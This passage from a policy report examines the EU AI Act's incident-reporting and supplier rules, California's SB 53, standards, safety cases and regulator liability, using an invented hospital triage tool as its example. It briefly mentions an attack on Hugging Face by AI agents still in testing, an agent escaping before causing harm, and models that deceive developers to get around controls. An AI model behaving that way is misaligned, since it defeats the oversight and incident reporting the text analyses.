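A separate rule covers suppliers, such as the developer of the general model inside the hospital's tool. The software company and the developer would have to agree in writing on the information, access and help that the company needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

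*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, warns that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than these fixed roles. CERRE's earlier *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) accepts that it can help to make one company primarily responsible before release, but calls for extending accountability to everyone in the chain after release, when harms are harder to foresee. Shared accountability would suit the hospital, where the company, the managers and the clinician each see different errors. But they would still need separate tasks, or each could wait for the others to act.

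### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident once they establish a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers must inform the provider immediately.

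The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. If a software company retrained its model the day after a death and kept no copy of the old one, it could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. Article 73 does not list what a root-cause analysis must contain. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) came out in September, after the Act's deadline for final guidance.

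A missed cancer at the invented hospital might not be reported under Article 73 of the AI Act. If the tool is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, while injuries and deaths fall under the separate reporting rules for medical devices. This avoids duplicate reports, but an analyst who looked only at AI Act reports would miss most of the physical harm that medical AI causes.

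### What applies now

The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for making fake intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
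| Articles 9, 25 and 26 for uses such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9, 25 and 26 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

It is less clear whether Article 73 applies yet. The Omnibus did not postpone it by name, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so providers have hardly anything to report. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reports.

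The new ban is the clearest example of a foreseeability rule already in force. It covers apps built to undress people in photographs, but also any system for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not taken adequate precautions, including against foreseeable misuse. Under the ban, the maker of an app like the one used against the girls in Almendralejo could no longer blame only the students.

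If the software company sells its first copy before August 2028, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change. A private hospital could therefore use an unimproved model indefinitely. A major redesign to make the model safer would trigger the full set of duties, which gives the company a reason to put it off.

### Rules for frontier developers

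The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how they can do so. Signing it is voluntary. The Omnibus notes that such codes have limited legal effect, although developers may rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

Signatories have to analyse at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they write scenarios, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. The code calls for state-of-the-art methods but does not specify which ones.

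The Code is stricter about who does the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, so naming someone in an FMEA row without giving them a budget would not be enough.

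California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

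| | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Risk analysis | Scenarios, risk models and estimates | Assessments under the developer's own framework, with published summaries |
| Responsibilities | Four kinds, with resources | Internal governance of the developer's choosing |
| First incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
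| Root-cause analysis | Required | Not required |

SB 53 requires an incident report to give only the date, a short plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, so a company could comply in a paragraph. The code requires the company to describe the outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists further steps: updates every four weeks, a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and records kept for at least five years.

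The code's root-cause analysis focuses on the model, as do most of METR's proposed questions for investigators. A developer could complete the analysis without recording which managers approved a risky test.

Both sets of rules may also leave serious warning signs unreported. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though it has a separate category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the EU Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on harm, so an agent's escape may not be reportable if it is stopped before it causes harm. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning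 OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Standards leave the method open

Legislators often leave technical detail to standards bodies. Several standards call for some analysis of risks, hazards or failures in AI, but they largely let the company choose how to do it:

| Standard | Subject | Status | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Managing AI risk | Guidance, 2023 | Open |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management systems for AI | Requirements, 2023 | Open |
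| ISO 14971 | Risk in medical devices, including software | Requirements, 2019 | Open; a companion guide describes FMEA and fault trees |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | Technical report, 2024 | Open |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Specification, 2024 | Safety analysis required, technique open |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 | Safety case required, technique open |

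The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting another standard, prEN 18228, to support Article 9. Late standards were one reason for the postponement in July 2026.

Khlaaf distinguishes a risk management framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which helps an organisation deal with its risks in general, from a risk assessment, which examines a particular system. The distinction matters to buyers of AI because the invented software company could hold a valid certificate for its management system without having found the failure that harms a patient.

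Khlaaf would also object to a standard that required FMEA, because engineers developed it for hardware parts that fail at random, while software fails systematically because of its design. She recommends building on MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard that starts from hazards to the whole system. Her objection applies strongly to calculated failure rates but less to the worksheet, which can record a systematic cause such as missing training letters. Even if a standard required one method, results could still differ, as they did in the antibiotic study of FMEA.

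### The safety case

A regulator who receives a 200-row worksheet still has to work out whether the system is safe enough. A safety case is meant to answer that question with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The writer starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller ones and explains how the evidence supports each. A hazard log supports the safety case by tracking each hazard and the action taken, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

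Part of a case for the invented hospital might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Person responsible | Possible challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model marks few urgent letters routine | Test on old letters with known outcomes | Software company's head of testing | The test contained only four rare cancers |
| Clinicians catch most of those errors | Timed trial with wrongly marked letters | Outpatient manager | The trial allowed two minutes a letter and the rota allows 36 seconds |
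| The hospital will notice if the model gets worse | Plan to compare late diagnoses with the marks | Hospital's safety lead | Nobody has paid for the comparison |

The second challenge is possible only because the same row lists the claim, the evidence and the manager. If the trial and the rota were in separate documents, each might look fine on its own.

OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The earlier review is valuable because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and had not been released.

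In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues criticised the way AI researchers write such cases. They found that the hazards were inconsistent and loosely defined, and that it was unclear which ones a developer should include. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, without an argument for why those tests are enough. Many cases also concentrate on the decision to release a system. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and passing tests is only part of the evidence.

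OpenAI's staged reviews partly address the last criticism, but the first one comes after the model has been trained. A fuller case would also cover how the developer chose the training data and methods. Staged reviews also leave open which hazards the case should include. A developer that makes this choice can omit the hazards it finds hardest to control, and a regulator can make it well only if its staff understand the models well enough to notice what is missing.

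Some researchers doubt that safety cases help. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead, because arguing for a conclusion can distort how people think. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", where a case becomes a formality that justifies a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case grows out of risk management from the start of development. That is a good way to write one, but a company under pressure to release a model can still write a case just to justify the release. A reviewer with the power to reject the case protects against this better than the format does.

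### When the regulator is at fault

Regulators can accept a poor analysis or delegate its review to someone unsuitable, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. They can also have no rule that requires an analysis, as was the case in Arizona for Uber's tests.

The usual remedy is an inquiry by legislators or safety investigators. It can establish what a regulator knew and recommend changes, but it cannot compensate victims and usually cannot compel anyone to adopt the changes. The US Department of Transportation must reply to NTSB recommendations within 90 days, but Arizona had no such obligation.

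In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. It can cancel a decision or order the body to decide again, but it seldom substitutes its own view of the engineering or awards damages. Companies find this remedy easier to use than victims do. An AI company fined by the EU's AI Office can ask the Court of Justice to cancel the fine. A patient who thinks the Office should have acted will struggle to get a hearing, because individuals usually have to show that a decision concerns them directly and individually. US courts likewise presume that they cannot review an agency's choice not to enforce a rule.

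The Omnibus adds a modest check. If a national authority gives the AI Office good reason to suspect a breach by a company the Office supervises, the Office must, within four months, either announce that it will act or explain why it won't. Later inquiries can examine a written refusal, but the patient has no right to demand one.

Victims can sometimes sue the state for damages, but immunity blocks many claims. The US government allows negligence suits against itself, except over "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve judgment about policy. After a fire on a Boeing 707 in 1973 killed most of the people on board, families and the airline blamed careless certification. The Supreme Court rejected their claims in 1984 because the FAA's choice to rely on spot checks was discretionary. In 1988 the court allowed a suit by the family of a child who had caught polio from a vaccine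 to proceed, because they alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required.

In the EU, a claimant seeking damages from a public authority must show that it committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule intended to give rights to individuals, and that the breach directly caused the loss. In 2004 the Court of Justice held that EU banking rules gave German depositors no right to compensation from the state for poor supervision. A patient who sued over poor supervision under the AI Act would face the same argument. Suing over the postponement of the Act's rules would be harder still, since courts give legislators wide freedom to decide when a law takes effect.

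Delegating safety checks can give victims another party to sue. In Europe, private companies called notified bodies assess many medical devices. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to inspect devices or make surprise visits, but must act on evidence that a device may not meet the legal requirements. National law determines whether the body must compensate patients. A German patient lost her case, while a French appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. Under the Omnibus, notified bodies that test certain AI systems for the Commission act on its behalf. This may give claimants an argument that the EU is responsible for those bodies' mistakes, though no court has considered it.

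One reason for immunity is that a regulator that had to pay for every bad approval, but not for the harm done by delay, would approve too little. Another is that the manufacturer is usually more to blame and knows more about the product. These reasons are much weaker when officials skip a check that the law required, which is roughly the distinction in the two American cases.

The wording of a regulator's duties therefore affects whether anyone can enforce them. Suppose the invented hospital were in the United States and a federal rule told the regulator to "consider the accuracy" of the tool. Approving it without evidence about the clinician's review would probably be a protected judgment. If the rule instead forbade approval until the regulator had seen how many wrong marks get past the model and a reviewer together, skipping that step could expose the government to a claim. Regulators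 who write their own rules have a reason to prefer the first wording.
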